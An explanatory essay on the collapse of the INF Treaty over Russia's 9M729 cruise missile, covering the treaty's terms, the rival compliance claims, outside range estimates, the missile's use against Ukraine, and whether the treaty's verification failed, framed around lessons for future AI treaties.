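# The collapse of the INF Treaty over Russia's 9M729 missile, and its lessons for AI treaties

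## What the INF Treaty banned and how it ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty was a 1987 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of secretly testing and then deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, which NATO calls the SSC-8. Russia maintained that the missile was legal. Researchers who work on possible international agreements to limit artificial intelligence, including Mauricio Baker and Matthijs Maas, have since taken an interest in the treaty as they look to arms control for precedents.

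### The weapons and the bargain

A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft with a warhead. The treaty defines it as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift over most of its flight path (Reagan Library, 1987). A ballistic missile, by contrast, burns its engines early and then coasts along an arc. The American Tomahawk, for example, is a cruise missile that is slow for a missile but hard to detect because it flies about 30 metres off the ground. ABC News' *Germany reaches deal with US to buy long-range Tomahawk missiles, Merz says* (2026) puts its range at around 1,600 kilometres. "Ground-launched" means fired from land, often from a vehicle that can drive away and hide. The missile itself may be nearly identical to one that a ship or a bomber carries, which caused trouble later.

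The INF Treaty grew out of Western Europe's alarm at the SS-20, a Soviet ballistic missile that carried three nuclear warheads about 4,000 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, a briefing for the US Congress last updated in August 2019, explains that the SS-20 could hit most NATO countries from bases inside the Soviet Union, but not the United States. NATO had no missiles or aircraft in Western Europe that could strike Moscow in return. The allies worried that an American president would not use long-range weapons to defend them if that invited a Soviet strike on American cities, and people asked whether Washington would "trade New York for Bonn".

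NATO responded in December 1979 with a two-track decision. The United States would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in five European countries while offering to negotiate. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed that both sides eliminate their missiles of this kind. Few people had expected the Soviet Union to give up the SS-20 entirely, and for years it refused. Nearly three million people across Europe protested against the American missiles in October 1983. When the first ones arrived later that year, the Soviet negotiators walked out, and they stayed away until March 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev offered in October 1986 to remove all such missiles from Europe, and by June 1987 he had essentially accepted Reagan's proposal. The two leaders signed the treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

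Each side gave up missiles to get the other's removed, but it gave up less than it seems. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's defence secretary, conceded to the Senate that the Soviet Union could retarget its long-range missiles on Europe "with some disruption to their programming". The United States could likewise use its long-range missiles to cover the targets of the missiles it gave up.

### What the ban covered

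Neither party could possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched missile in the banned ranges, or keep launchers for one. Despite its name, the treaty covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones. If one missile of a type was banned, all missiles of that type were, and a single test of such a missile from a launcher meant that every launcher of that type was banned too.

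Whether a new missile fell under the ban depended on its range capability, which the treaty defined differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. A ballistic missile's range was the longest distance it had flown in a test. A cruise missile's range was the farthest it could fly in its standard design mode before running out of fuel, so one with fuel for 600 kilometres would have broken the treaty even if every test had stopped at 400.

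The treaty did not limit missiles launched from ships, submarines or aircraft, whatever their range, or interceptors built solely to shoot down objects in the air or in space. A party could also test a naval cruise missile on land if it used a fixed launcher that was only for tests and looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

Both countries destroyed their missiles as planned. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 and the United States 846, for a total of 2,692. The United States destroyed its last ones in late April and early May 1991, according to the Atomic Archive's history, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Crews cut the American cruise missiles in two lengthwise and crushed their nose sections. Both countries could keep the nuclear warheads and guidance systems for other uses. The two powers had never before agreed to unequal cuts, or to ban a whole category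 of weapon that both had already deployed and thought vital.

The parties monitored each other with national technical means, the treaty's term for a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. Each promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide things from them. Until 2001, each party also carried out on-site inspections at the other's declared facilities. The treaty set up a Special Verification Commission, which had to meet whenever either party asked, to "resolve questions relating to compliance" and to agree on improvements. Only the two parties sat on it, and the treaty provided no judge or other way to decide a case on which they disagreed. Either party could withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests.

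### The countries outside

The treaty bound only the United States and the Soviet Union, and later the Soviet Union's successor states. Other countries kept acquiring the types of missiles it banned.

Russia felt this first, because of its geography. According to Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, his Russian counterpart, Sergei Ivanov, told him in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to deploy such missiles against Iran, Pakistan and China. Russian officials complained in public too. Anatoly Antonov, a deputy defence minister, said in 2014 that almost 30 countries had intermediate-range missiles, most of them close to Russia. Russia had also proposed at the United Nations in 2007 that the treaty be opened to every state with such weapons. The United States backed the proposal in a joint statement, but no other country joined.

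The Congressional Research Service suggests that Russia may have turned to building its own missiles after that failure. But Daniel Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in 2018 that covert development of the 9M729 had begun "probably by the mid-2000s". If he was right, Russia was already working on the missile when it asked the rest of the world to join the ban.

Russia also had reasons besides its neighbours for objecting to the treaty. In 2007 President Putin threatened to leave it over American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic, since missiles of the banned ranges could have struck those sites. Russian planners also worried about NATO's accurate conventional weapons, including the sea-launched Tomahawk, which the treaty did not cover. Yuriy Baluyevskiy, a former head of the Russian General Staff, said in 2014 that missiles of the banned ranges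 could be aimed at cities in Poland, Romania and the Baltic states and would "cool the heads" of their leaders. A wider treaty would probably not have satisfied Russians who wanted the missiles for that purpose.

When President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, he cited both Russia's violation and China's absence from the treaty. He said both countries were expanding their intermediate-range forces and the United States would have to develop such weapons too. It is hard to tell from the public statements how much China influenced the decision. The United States later based its formal case for withdrawal on Russia's breach, but even if Russia had returned to compliance, China would still have been outside the treaty.

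### From private complaint to withdrawal

American officials first raised the missile with Moscow in May 2013, about five years after the tests began. They told NATO allies in January 2014 and went public that July, when the State Department used its annual compliance report to accuse Russia of violating the treaty, and President Obama wrote to Putin about it. The report gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence. At a meeting in September 2014, Russia denied the charge and complained, with some justification, that it had received nothing specific to answer. The State Department later said it had given Russia more than enough information to identify the missile, including the coordinates of tests and the names of the companies involved.

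The Special Verification Commission took up the dispute only in November 2016, at American request. Both sides presented their complaints, including several from Russia about American weapons, but made no progress. According to later press accounts, Russia had begun to deploy the missile within weeks.

The Trump administration spent most of 2017 reviewing the treaty. In late November it disclosed the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but denied that it could fly to a range the treaty banned. On 8 December, the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, the administration announced a plan to continue diplomacy, impose sanctions on companies that had worked on the missile, and research an American ground-launched missile. The treaty allowed such research but banned building or flying the missile. The Commission met for a second time within days. The participants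 agreed that the treaty mattered and that they would work to preserve it, but they came no closer to agreement about the missile.

Trump's announcement came ten months later. On 4 December 2018 his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared Russia in material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to entitle the other party to suspend its obligations, and gave Moscow 60 days to return to compliance. At a last meeting in Geneva in January 2019, according to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused because looking at the missile would not show them how far it could fly, and insisted that Russia destroy it. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its participation and gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its participation the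 same day. The treaty lapsed six months later, on 2 August.

### After the treaty

Putin then declared a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy missiles of the banned ranges in any region until American ones appeared there. The United States and its allies rejected the offer almost at once because, in their view, the 9M729s Russia had already deployed contradicted it. Putin returned to the idea in October 2020, proposing that inspectors verify the absence of the 9M729 from Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic, in exchange for visits to the American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). By January 2022 the United States was willing to discuss limits on deployment, but it withdrew from the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

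On 4 August 2025, in a statement carried by the state news agency TASS, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that the conditions for the moratorium had vanished and that Russia no longer considered itself bound by it. The ministry mainly cited Typhon, a US Army ground launcher that can fire the Tomahawk and that American troops had taken to exercises in the Philippines and Australia. Liang notes that Russia by then had at least four 9M729 battalions and possibly a fifth.

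Russia also had a newer ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, which it first fired in November 2024 at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, with inert projectiles in place of explosive warheads. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) estimates that it can carry up to six nuclear warheads about 3,500 kilometres, well within the range the INF Treaty banned. The US government says that the Oreshnik derives from the RS-26, which Russia flew about 5,800 kilometres in 2012 and afterwards only about 2,050. The treaty classed a ballistic missile by its longest test, so the one long flight seems to have been enough to put the RS-26 outside the ban, and the United States never alleged that the missile violated the treaty.

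Russia had begun serial production of the Oreshnik by August 2025. That December, Lewis and his colleagues used satellite images to identify a former airfield in eastern Belarus as the missile's likely base there. Ukraine's intelligence chief says that units of the brigade that operates the missile are now in Belarus (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat*). On 18 November 2026, the Russian outlet Vesti quoted Belarus's foreign minister calling the deployment a forced response to militarisation in the European Union (Миронов, 2026, *В МИД Белоруссии объяснили размещение "Орешника" в республике*).

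The American missiles have gone mostly to Asia, which gives some support to the view that China mattered in 2018. In February 2026 the United States said it would send more launchers to the Philippines (Gomez, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*, 2026). A Typhon system went to Kanoya, in southern Japan, for exercises. In September the Japanese authorities announced that the system would move to storage at the American air base at Kadena, on Okinawa, by mid-October. They gave no end date, and the mayor of Kadena told them he feared a permanent deployment (Xinhua, *Town in Japan's Okinawa protests planned storage of U.S. Typhon missile system*, 2026). Russia and China have sent Japan notes of protest.

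Plans for Europe have kept changing. In 2024 the Biden administration promised to station Typhon in Germany temporarily, but Höller (2026), in *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown*, reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration had in effect shelved the idea. ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) relayed one explanation from a media report, that the Pentagon feared provoking Russia. In July Germany struck a deal to buy Tomahawks. The first delivery is expected in 2031, according to internal documents described in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

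New START, which capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had counted ballistic missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres, while the INF Treaty had banned ground-launched missiles with ranges below that. Since New START expired, no treaty has limited either group.

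## Did Russia break the treaty?

Russia very probably broke the INF Treaty, but the United States has never published the evidence that would show it directly. By 2018 both governments accepted that the 9M729 existed, that Russia's army had it on road-mobile launchers, and that no test from such a launcher had gone beyond 500 kilometres. They disagreed about a separate set of longer flights from a fixed launcher, and about whether the missile on those flights was the 9M729.

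### The American case

Daniel Coats, the Director of National Intelligence, made the most detailed public statement of the charge at a press briefing in November 2018. His opening remarks, published by his office as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, describe a missile that the Novator design bureau developed alongside others that closely resembled it. He said Russia began flight tests in the late 2000s and finished them by 2015. It first fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then fired the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one.

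Each half of this programme would have looked legal on its own. Article VII of the treaty let both countries test sea- and air-launched missiles on land from a fixed test launcher, provided that the missile was not one "to be used in a ground-based mode" (Arms Control Association, *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 1987). So Russia could fire a naval missile 2,000 kilometres from a fixed test launcher without breaking the treaty. It could also fire an army missile from a truck if the missile's range capability was below 500 kilometres.

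If the two sets of tests involved the same missile, Russia broke the treaty. The long flights show the missile's range. The treaty counted the distance a cruise missile's fuel could carry it, so a single flight of 1,000 kilometres in its standard design mode would establish a range capability of at least that distance. The flights from the truck show that it is a ground-based weapon. Although those flights were short, each was a flight test of a banned missile because the missile could have flown farther. The treaty treated all missiles of a type alike, so every 9M729 that Russia built was also banned, along with every launcher of the type that had fired it.

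Coats believed that Russia had planned it this way and had expected its tests of legal missiles at the same site to hide the violation. If so, the missile was always meant to be ground-based, so the exemption for fixed launchers never applied and the first long flight broke the treaty. If Novator instead began with a naval missile that the army later adopted, the long flights were legal, but Russia still broke the treaty when it first launched the missile from a truck.

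All of this depends on the missiles being the same. If Russia had built a land version with a much smaller fuel tank, that version would have had a shorter range, and Russia could have argued that the long flights were irrelevant to it. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, judge that "by all indications" the United States had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical. The United States never released that evidence to Russia or the public, but it did show it to some of its NATO allies, who supported the American conclusion. Their agreement is some evidence for that conclusion, although they could judge only what the United States chose to share.

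### The Russian case

Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, answered Coats in an interview with the newspaper *Kommersant*, translated in MEMRI's *Deputy FM Ryabkov* (2018). He said that Russia had neither produced nor tested any missile that the treaty banned. He described the 9M729 as an upgrade of the cruise missile in the Iskander-M, a mobile system that the army already had, and said the upgrade was mainly meant to provide a more effective warhead. He also said that Russian troops had fired the 9M729 to its maximum range during an exercise in September 2017, and that it flew about 480 kilometres.

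As for the long flights, Ryabkov said the Americans were wrong about when Russia had tested the 9M729 and about the types of launcher. He said Russia had tested many missiles of various classes, from various launchers, in the part of the Kapustin Yar test range whose coordinates Washington had supplied. The natural reading is that American analysts had attributed another missile's flights to the 9M729, though he did not say so outright. Podvig and Woolf understand the Russian position the same way. The idea isn't absurd, since Coats himself said that Novator was working on similar missiles at the time and that Russia tested legal ones at the same site.

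Ryabkov also complained that the United States had never supplied the data from which it worked out the missile's range, and had refused to analyse the data jointly. He said it had given Russia the dates of the suspect flights only five days before announcing its withdrawal. That and the State Department's claim to have handed over the coordinates of the tests could both be true, since coordinates without dates would not identify particular flights at a busy range. His complaint that Russia had to press the United States for the missile's name is less persuasive, because the United States had named the companies that built it, and Podvig and Woolf think it "virtually certain" that Russia could identify the missile.

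The weakest part of the Russian case is Ryabkov's passing objection that American experts went far beyond what the treaty required when they asked which missiles Russia had tested at the site over a longer period. He may have been right about the treaty, but if the long flights belonged to a naval missile, Russia's best defence would have been to name that missile and give its test dates. Coats said that Russia refused to answer questions about the fixed-launcher tests at all. Ryabkov cited secrecy, describing the requests as an attempt to "scan" Russian weapons research.

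In the same interview he ruled out showing the missile, which he thought would set a bad precedent. Within weeks Russia changed its mind, and on 23 January 2019 the Defence Ministry invited foreign military attachés and journalists to a park outside Moscow. TASS reported that they saw a launcher and one of the containers in which the missile is carried and fired. Lieutenant-General Mikhail Matveyevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, gave the range as 480 kilometres, according to TASS's *Russia’s new missile does not violate INF Treaty*. The missile was 53 centimetres longer than its predecessor, the 9M728, and needed a new launcher, which held four missiles instead of two. Russia said that the extra length housed a larger warhead and guidance system and did not increase the range.

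The Congressional Research Service reports that no officials from the United States or other NATO countries attended the display. They dismissed it as public relations, and American officials repeated their objection that it could not show the missile's range. They were right about the range, because it depends on the fuel and the engine, and visitors could see neither in a closed container. Letting experts measure the fuel tank of an opened missile would have been much more informative.

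### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia accused the United States of three violations in return. It had raised two of them, about target missiles and armed drones, as early as 2000 and 2001, so it did not invent those two to deflect attention from the 9M729. But an American violation would not answer the specific charge against Russia, as a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) pointed out.

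The first charge concerned the rockets that the United States launches as targets when it tests missile defences. Russia objected that they have the characteristics of intermediate-range missiles, which is true. But the treaty expressly allowed each side to use such boosters for research under certain conditions. Their stages had to differ from those of the missiles the treaty eliminated, and each side could use them only to test something other than the boosters themselves. Each side also had to launch them from fixed launchers at declared sites, and could have no more than 35 of these launchers. Jon Wolfsthal, a White House official, told Exchange Monitor that the United States used its boosters only to test missile defences. To prove a violation, Russia would have needed to show that the United States had broken one of the treaty's conditions, not just that the boosters resembled banned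 missiles.

The charge about armed drones was stronger than the American reply suggested. An armed drone fits the treaty's general definition of a cruise missile, since it is unmanned, propels itself and flies on its wings. Wolfsthal's answer that "a UAV is a UAV" and not a cruise missile only restates the American position. A better answer is that the treaty measures range from the point of launch to "the point of impact", and a drone that drops its weapons and flies home has no point of impact. A drone also takes off from a runway, whereas the treaty describes a fixed launcher or a vehicle that raises and fires a missile. The wording was loose enough to argue over, but reading it to cover reusable aircraft is a stretch.

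Only the third charge has real technical merit. The American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland use a land-based version of the Mk-41, a launcher that also fires Tomahawks from US Navy ships. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov's opening remarks at the briefing* (2019) called deploying launchers with this capability a violation. The United States denied it, and the treaty's text favours the American side. The treaty exempted the interceptors at these sites. A launcher counted as a cruise-missile launcher if one of its type had contained or launched a ground-launched cruise missile, and Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) notes that the Tomahawk was then only a sea-launched weapon.

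Russia could fairly resent that a cruise missile's legal status depended on what it could do, while a launcher's depended largely on what it had already done. The Mk-41 launchers in Romania could be entirely legal and still leave Russian planners worried about what the United States might later load into them. Podvig and Woolf observe that the United States never managed to allay that concern. The concern was a reason to negotiate further safeguards, but it did not put the launchers in breach of the treaty.

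### Working out the range from outside

In August 2025 the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann tried to settle the 9M729's range without secret data. His calculation, in The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, starts from Russia's own claims. Russia admitted that the 9M729 is 53 centimetres longer than the 9M728, which appears to be about as long as a related export missile that measures 6.2 metres without its booster. That would make the 9M729 about 6.73 metres long, which matches a drawing published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The drawing also gives a diameter of 51.3 centimetres.

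Hoffmann estimates from this that the missile could hold about 433 litres of fuel, or 407 kilograms of a dense jet fuel that he thinks Russia has. He subtracts the space taken up by the folded wings, assumes that a quarter of the air-inlet section can hold fuel, and sets aside ten per cent of the volume for structure, plumbing and unusable fuel. Published figures for the engine imply that it burns about 314 kilograms an hour at full thrust. He assumes that cruising at 800 kilometres an hour takes 60 per cent of full thrust and so burns 188 kilograms an hour. The missile could then fly for about 2.16 hours and cover roughly 1,728 kilometres.

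The last three digits of the estimate are unreliable, because the drawing may have come from Sputnik's own graphics team and the fuel and cruising thrust are guesses. But the estimate is far above the legal limit of 500 kilometres. With half as much fuel, the missile would still fly more than 860 kilometres. To stay under 500, it could carry no more than about 118 kilograms of fuel, less than a third of what Hoffmann thinks would fit. He says that Russia's diagrams at the 2019 display did show a tank that small, but he finds it "comically small" for a missile of this size.

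If the whole 53 centimetres is taken back out of the fuel tank, the same arithmetic gives the older 9M728 a range of about 1,300 kilometres. But the United States never accused Russia over the 9M728, and the State Department took care to say that the offending missile was a different one. Hoffmann suspects that the 9M728 broke the treaty too, and that it escaped notice because Russia never tested it beyond 500 kilometres. He may be right, but both missiles may instead hold less fuel than their size suggests, in which case his estimate for the 9M729 is also too high. His work shows that a missile of these dimensions could easily have flown beyond the limit, but it cannot show what Russia put inside the 9M729.

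### The missile in Ukraine

On 31 October 2025 Reuters quoted Andrii Sybiha, Ukraine's foreign minister, as saying that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine in recent months. This was the first confirmation that Russia had used the missile in combat. An official whom Reuters did not name said that Russia had launched it 23 times since 21 August, and that Ukraine had also recorded two launches in 2022. A military source, also unnamed, said that one fired on 5 October had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine's Prosecutor General's Office has since given the same distance publicly, according to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet. United24 also cited a law enforcement source as saying that Russia had launched at least four more on 17 February 2026.

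All of these officials work for a country at war with Russia, and Sybiha was using the news to argue for more long-range weapons for Ukraine, so the wreckage is better evidence. The 5 October missile hit a house in Lapaiivka, a village near Lviv, and killed at least four people. Reuters examined pictures of the debris, and two fragments were marked 9M729. Jeffrey Lewis, whose team later located the Oreshnik's likely base in Belarus, said that the engine and other parts looked as he would expect. In February 2026 Reuters reported on ten images of fragments that Ukrainian law enforcement sources said came from four regions in western Ukraine. Analysts at the defence intelligence company Janes thought it highly likely that the fragments were from the 9M729, though Reuters could not verify where or when the images were taken.

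Lapaiivka is more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Unless Russia fired from somewhere else, such as Belarus, the missile that landed there flew past the old limit, even if the figure of 1,200 kilometres is wrong. The Kremlin has not denied the report. When journalists asked about it, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, referred them to the Defence Ministry (Dawn, *Kremlin refers questions to defence ministry on Russian missile strikes on Ukraine*, 2025).

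Hoffmann treated the news as confirmation, and in a post quoted in The War Zone's *Russia’s Treaty-Busting Screwdriver Cruise Missile Used Against Ukraine* he called his own estimate conservative. But the flights don't quite settle whether Russia broke the treaty. They broke no limit themselves, because the treaty ended in August 2019, and Russia then had six years in which it could legally give the missile a larger tank or a better engine. Russia may have built the missile it flew in 2025 long after the treaty lapsed, so its range may differ from that of the earlier missiles. The two launches in 2022 were closer to the treaty period, but Reuters gave no distances for them.

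Still, the flights make the American account much more likely. The United States said the missile could fly well over 500 kilometres, and a missile with the same designation later did. The Russian account can be true only if Russia built a missile with a range just under the limit, then more than doubled that range without renaming the missile. This is possible, but there is no evidence that Russia extended the range.

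### What would settle the matter

The most direct proof would be whatever evidence persuaded American analysts that the missiles in the two series of tests were identical. Hoffmann infers from official statements that the United States had satellite images and telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight. Telemetry from both series might show the same engine burning the same fuel at the same rate. The United States had a reason to withhold this evidence. Coats said that Russia kept asking for more information to find out how the Americans had detected the violation, and publishing the evidence could still expose a working source.

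Russia, too, could settle the matter by naming the missile that flew from the fixed launcher and releasing the test records, or by letting outside experts open a 9M729 from before August 2019 and measure its fuel tank. If Ryabkov was telling the truth, this would clear Russia, though it would reveal some secrets about an older weapon.

The third possibility doesn't require either government's help. Conflict Armament Research's *Dating newly produced Russian missiles used in Kyiv attacks* describes how investigators used a 13-digit code on the wreckage of another Russian cruise missile, the Kh-101, to work out when it was made. One Kh-101 they examined dated from the spring of 2018. Reuters obtained pictures of 9M729 fragments, one of which has the serial number 0274, but that number by itself doesn't give a date. If investigators could show that a 9M729 was made before August 2019 and had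 flown more than 500 kilometres, Russia would have to explain how it had rebuilt a finished missile to fly farther.

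## Did verification fail?

The INF Treaty's inspectors could not have detected the 9M729, because inspections ended in 2001 and the missile's first known flight test was in 2008. American intelligence detected it, and the United States confronted Russia more than three years before Russia deployed it. Whether verification failed therefore depends partly on whether "verification" means only the inspections the two countries agreed to, or all their monitoring, including by satellites and spies.

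### What the inspectors could see

Each country gave the other a list of the missiles, launchers and support buildings that the treaty covered, accurate as of 1 November 1987, and updated it every six months. Under the treaty's text, published by the Reagan Library, inspectors had two months in the summer of 1988 to confirm the starting numbers by visiting the listed bases and support sites, other than missile factories. They then watched crews destroy the missiles and confirmed that the bases had closed. Each country could also make further visits to count what was at the sites, up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) reports a total of 1,391 inspections, 851 by the United States and 540 by the Soviet Union and later Russia.

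The treaty let inspectors monitor only one missile factory in each country, from outside the gates: the Votkinsk plant in Russia and a former missile plant at Magna, Utah. Up to 30 inspectors lived at each site and checked the vehicles that came out, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The United States wanted to check what left Votkinsk because the Soviet Union still assembled legal ballistic missiles there, and part of those missiles looked from the outside like part of a banned one. The treaty did not provide for this kind of monitoring at factories that made cruise missiles.

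The inspections ended at midnight on 31 May 2001 because the treaty had only ever provided for 13 years of them, although the ban itself was permanent. Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* quotes an American official's assurance that countries could still use national technical means and other ways of collecting data to check compliance. American inspectors also kept their post at Votkinsk under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. START I ran until 2009, so the United States still had the right to watch one Russian missile factory when the 9M729 first flew, but that right covered ballistic missiles, and the 9M729 is a cruise missile.

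The case that verification failed rests on the limits of the treaty's inspections and of its definition of range. Inspectors could visit only places that the other side had declared, and they went there to count missiles that already existed in 1987. Podvig and Woolf consider the procedures adequate for that job, but point out that the procedures were not designed to check the characteristics of new weapons. They also call the treaty's definition of a cruise missile's range, the distance it can fly before its fuel runs out, "rather vague". The Congressional Research Service explains that this distance depends on the missile's altitude and path, so analysts could seldom work it out from one flight. They would also need to estimate the missile's weight and how much fuel it held.

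American officials faced the same problem in January 2019, when they turned down Russia's offer to display the 9M729. The treaty had no agreed procedure for determining whether a new cruise missile was legal. This omission would have been a serious fault in a permanent ban even if the inspections had never lapsed.

### Five years from test to complaint

A different complaint is that the United States took too long to act on what it saw. The Congressional Research Service, relying on press reports, dates the first tests to 2008, which fits Coats's "late 2000s". Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state who led the talks with Russia, testified in late 2015 that the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. The Obama administration began to mention its concerns to members of Congress in late 2011. It first raised them with Moscow in May 2013, according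 to press reports, and Coats also gave 2013.

Gottemoeller said American analysts saw the missile at once but did not know what it was. It might have been a legal naval missile, so they had no reason to assume a violation. She said they learned only from later tests that Russia was launching it from the ground. In February 2014, two Republican senators, Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte, asked whether the administration had kept quiet to avoid endangering the Senate's approval of New START.

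Gottemoeller's account explains the first three years well, but the next year and a half less convincingly. By late 2011 officials were worried enough to brief Congress, and New START had been in force since that February, so neither ignorance nor the Senate debate easily explains why they waited until May 2013 to ask Russia about the missile. They may have wanted to be surer. The Congressional Research Service thinks a confident finding probably required data from more than a few launches. Still, officials probably spent some of the five years deciding what to do about the missile, and better sensors would not have shortened that time.

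### The case that monitoring worked

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the fullest argument that American monitoring worked. Baker tentatively concludes that the monitoring "was adequate", and gives most of the credit to national technical means. He argues that the United States made its accusation about five years after Russia began to develop the missile and two years before Russia finished testing it. The early tests may have been impossible to recognise as a violation. Five years after the accusation, according to American officials, Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles, which Baker puts at less than a fifteenth of the Soviet intermediate-range force before the treaty.

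The first of these figures is wrong as he states it. Baker cites Coats, but Coats's statement, as published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, says development started "probably by the mid-2000s", around eight years before the complaint, and the first tests came about five years before it. The mistake barely affects his argument, because the treaty allowed research and design, and Russia had nothing to hide from inspectors or satellites until it built or flew the missile. His figure of two years is right if the accusation dates from 2013, since Coats said that testing was complete by 2015, but the gap is only about one year if it is counted from the public charge in July 2014.

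The number of missiles deployed is harder to interpret, because Russia may have had its own reasons for building few. Gottemoeller gave exposure some of the credit, telling Congress in December 2015 that Russia had not begun to deploy the missile because doing so would confirm to the world that it was cheating. But Russia had only just finished testing, and it deployed the missile a year later anyway. The number does show that the United States had plenty of warning before the missile could make much military difference. James Mattis told senators before becoming defence secretary in 2017 that the missile threatened American forces and allies but would not give Russia a "significant military advantage".

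That is close to what the Reagan administration had promised. Paul Nitze, one of its arms control advisers, told the Senate in 1988 that he had high, though not perfect, confidence in the treaty's verification. He thought it would be "impossible for them to deploy a militarily meaningful military component" for any length of time without the United States getting some sign of it. Negotiators call such a deployment a militarily significant violation, meaning a breach large enough to change the military balance before the other side can respond. By that standard, the monitoring of the 9M729 succeeded, because the United States saw the missile eight years before Russia deployed it and had identified it as a violation at least three years before deployment. But Nitze said his confidence also rested on the clarity of the treaty's text, and the text was not clear enough about new cruise missiles.

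Baker claims more than this elsewhere in the study. He lists the INF Treaty's verification system among the strongest in wide use, and says that those systems have had no known major failures and detected the few serious violations known to have been attempted. But by 2008 inspections had ended and most of the INF system no longer existed. The United States was relying on national technical means and any spies it had, and Baker treats treaties with only national technical means as a weaker category. The discovery of the 9M729 is therefore good evidence that American intelligence was effective, but hardly any evidence for the system of data exchanges and inspections with which he groups it. That system may have been excellent, but neither side is known to have tried to cheat it.

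He also suggests in a footnote that monitoring flight tests "could be enough" to detect violations of the INF Treaty, since a country would have to fly a banned missile to banned ranges in order to develop or maintain it. The fixed-launcher rule undermines this argument, because a long flight was not in itself a violation, so analysts also had to match the missile to the one that Russia fired from a truck. They evidently did, but it took years, and flight data may not have been their only evidence. If Fabian Hoffmann is right about the older 9M728, flight-test monitoring missed that violation.

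### Secrecy and political will

Podvig and Woolf think the main problems began after the United States found the missile. They call the way the United States raised the matter "piecemeal and opaque". The two governments never agreed on the underlying facts, and for more than three years they argued outside the Special Verification Commission. The Obama administration wanted to persuade Russia to comply again, but apparently only if Russia first admitted the violation, even if Russia called it an accident. Russian leaders refused, and said they did not know what the United States wanted them to correct.

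Russia was also partly responsible. Either country could have called a meeting of the Commission at any time, and Russia never did. The two sides also had many opportunities to talk, with the White House counting more than 30 meetings over nearly six years. Podvig and Woolf accept that politics mattered most. In their view, Russia doubted whether to keep the treaty at all and the Trump administration was sceptical of arms control in general, so neither government was in a position to defend it. They compare the case with two earlier disputes that ended better.

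One concerned a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, and it required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outward, so that they could not guide interceptors over its territory. In the early 1980s the United States spotted the Soviet Union building one far inland. The Soviet Union said it was for tracking objects in space. *Krasnoyarsk* (Krepon, 2019) quotes a book by two former Soviet officials, who say the real reason was convenience, because a legal site in the far north would have meant building in harsh weather with no infrastructure nearby.

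The United States raised the matter in that treaty's commission in 1983 and publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in January 1984. Three members of Congress visited the radar in 1987. They largely agreed that it would be no use for directing a missile defence, but found that its position and direction broke the treaty. They also doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space, and Soviet representatives eventually conceded the point. The United States rejected offers to freeze construction or reorient the radar, and told Moscow that the Senate would be unlikely to approve START while the radar stood. In September 1989 the Soviet Union gave in, and it began to dismantle the radar the following year.

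The American charge was much easier to prove in this case. Anyone with a photograph and a map could see that the radar was in the wrong place, whereas the offending part of the 9M729 was inside a closed container. Even so, the Soviet Union denied the violation for about six years, roughly as long as the whole dispute over the 9M729. The evidence left it with no good defence, but it gave up the radar when Gorbachev wanted START more. That supports Podvig and Woolf's point about political will better than their point about secrecy. If the United States had published everything it knew about the 9M729, Russia might well have kept denying the violation.

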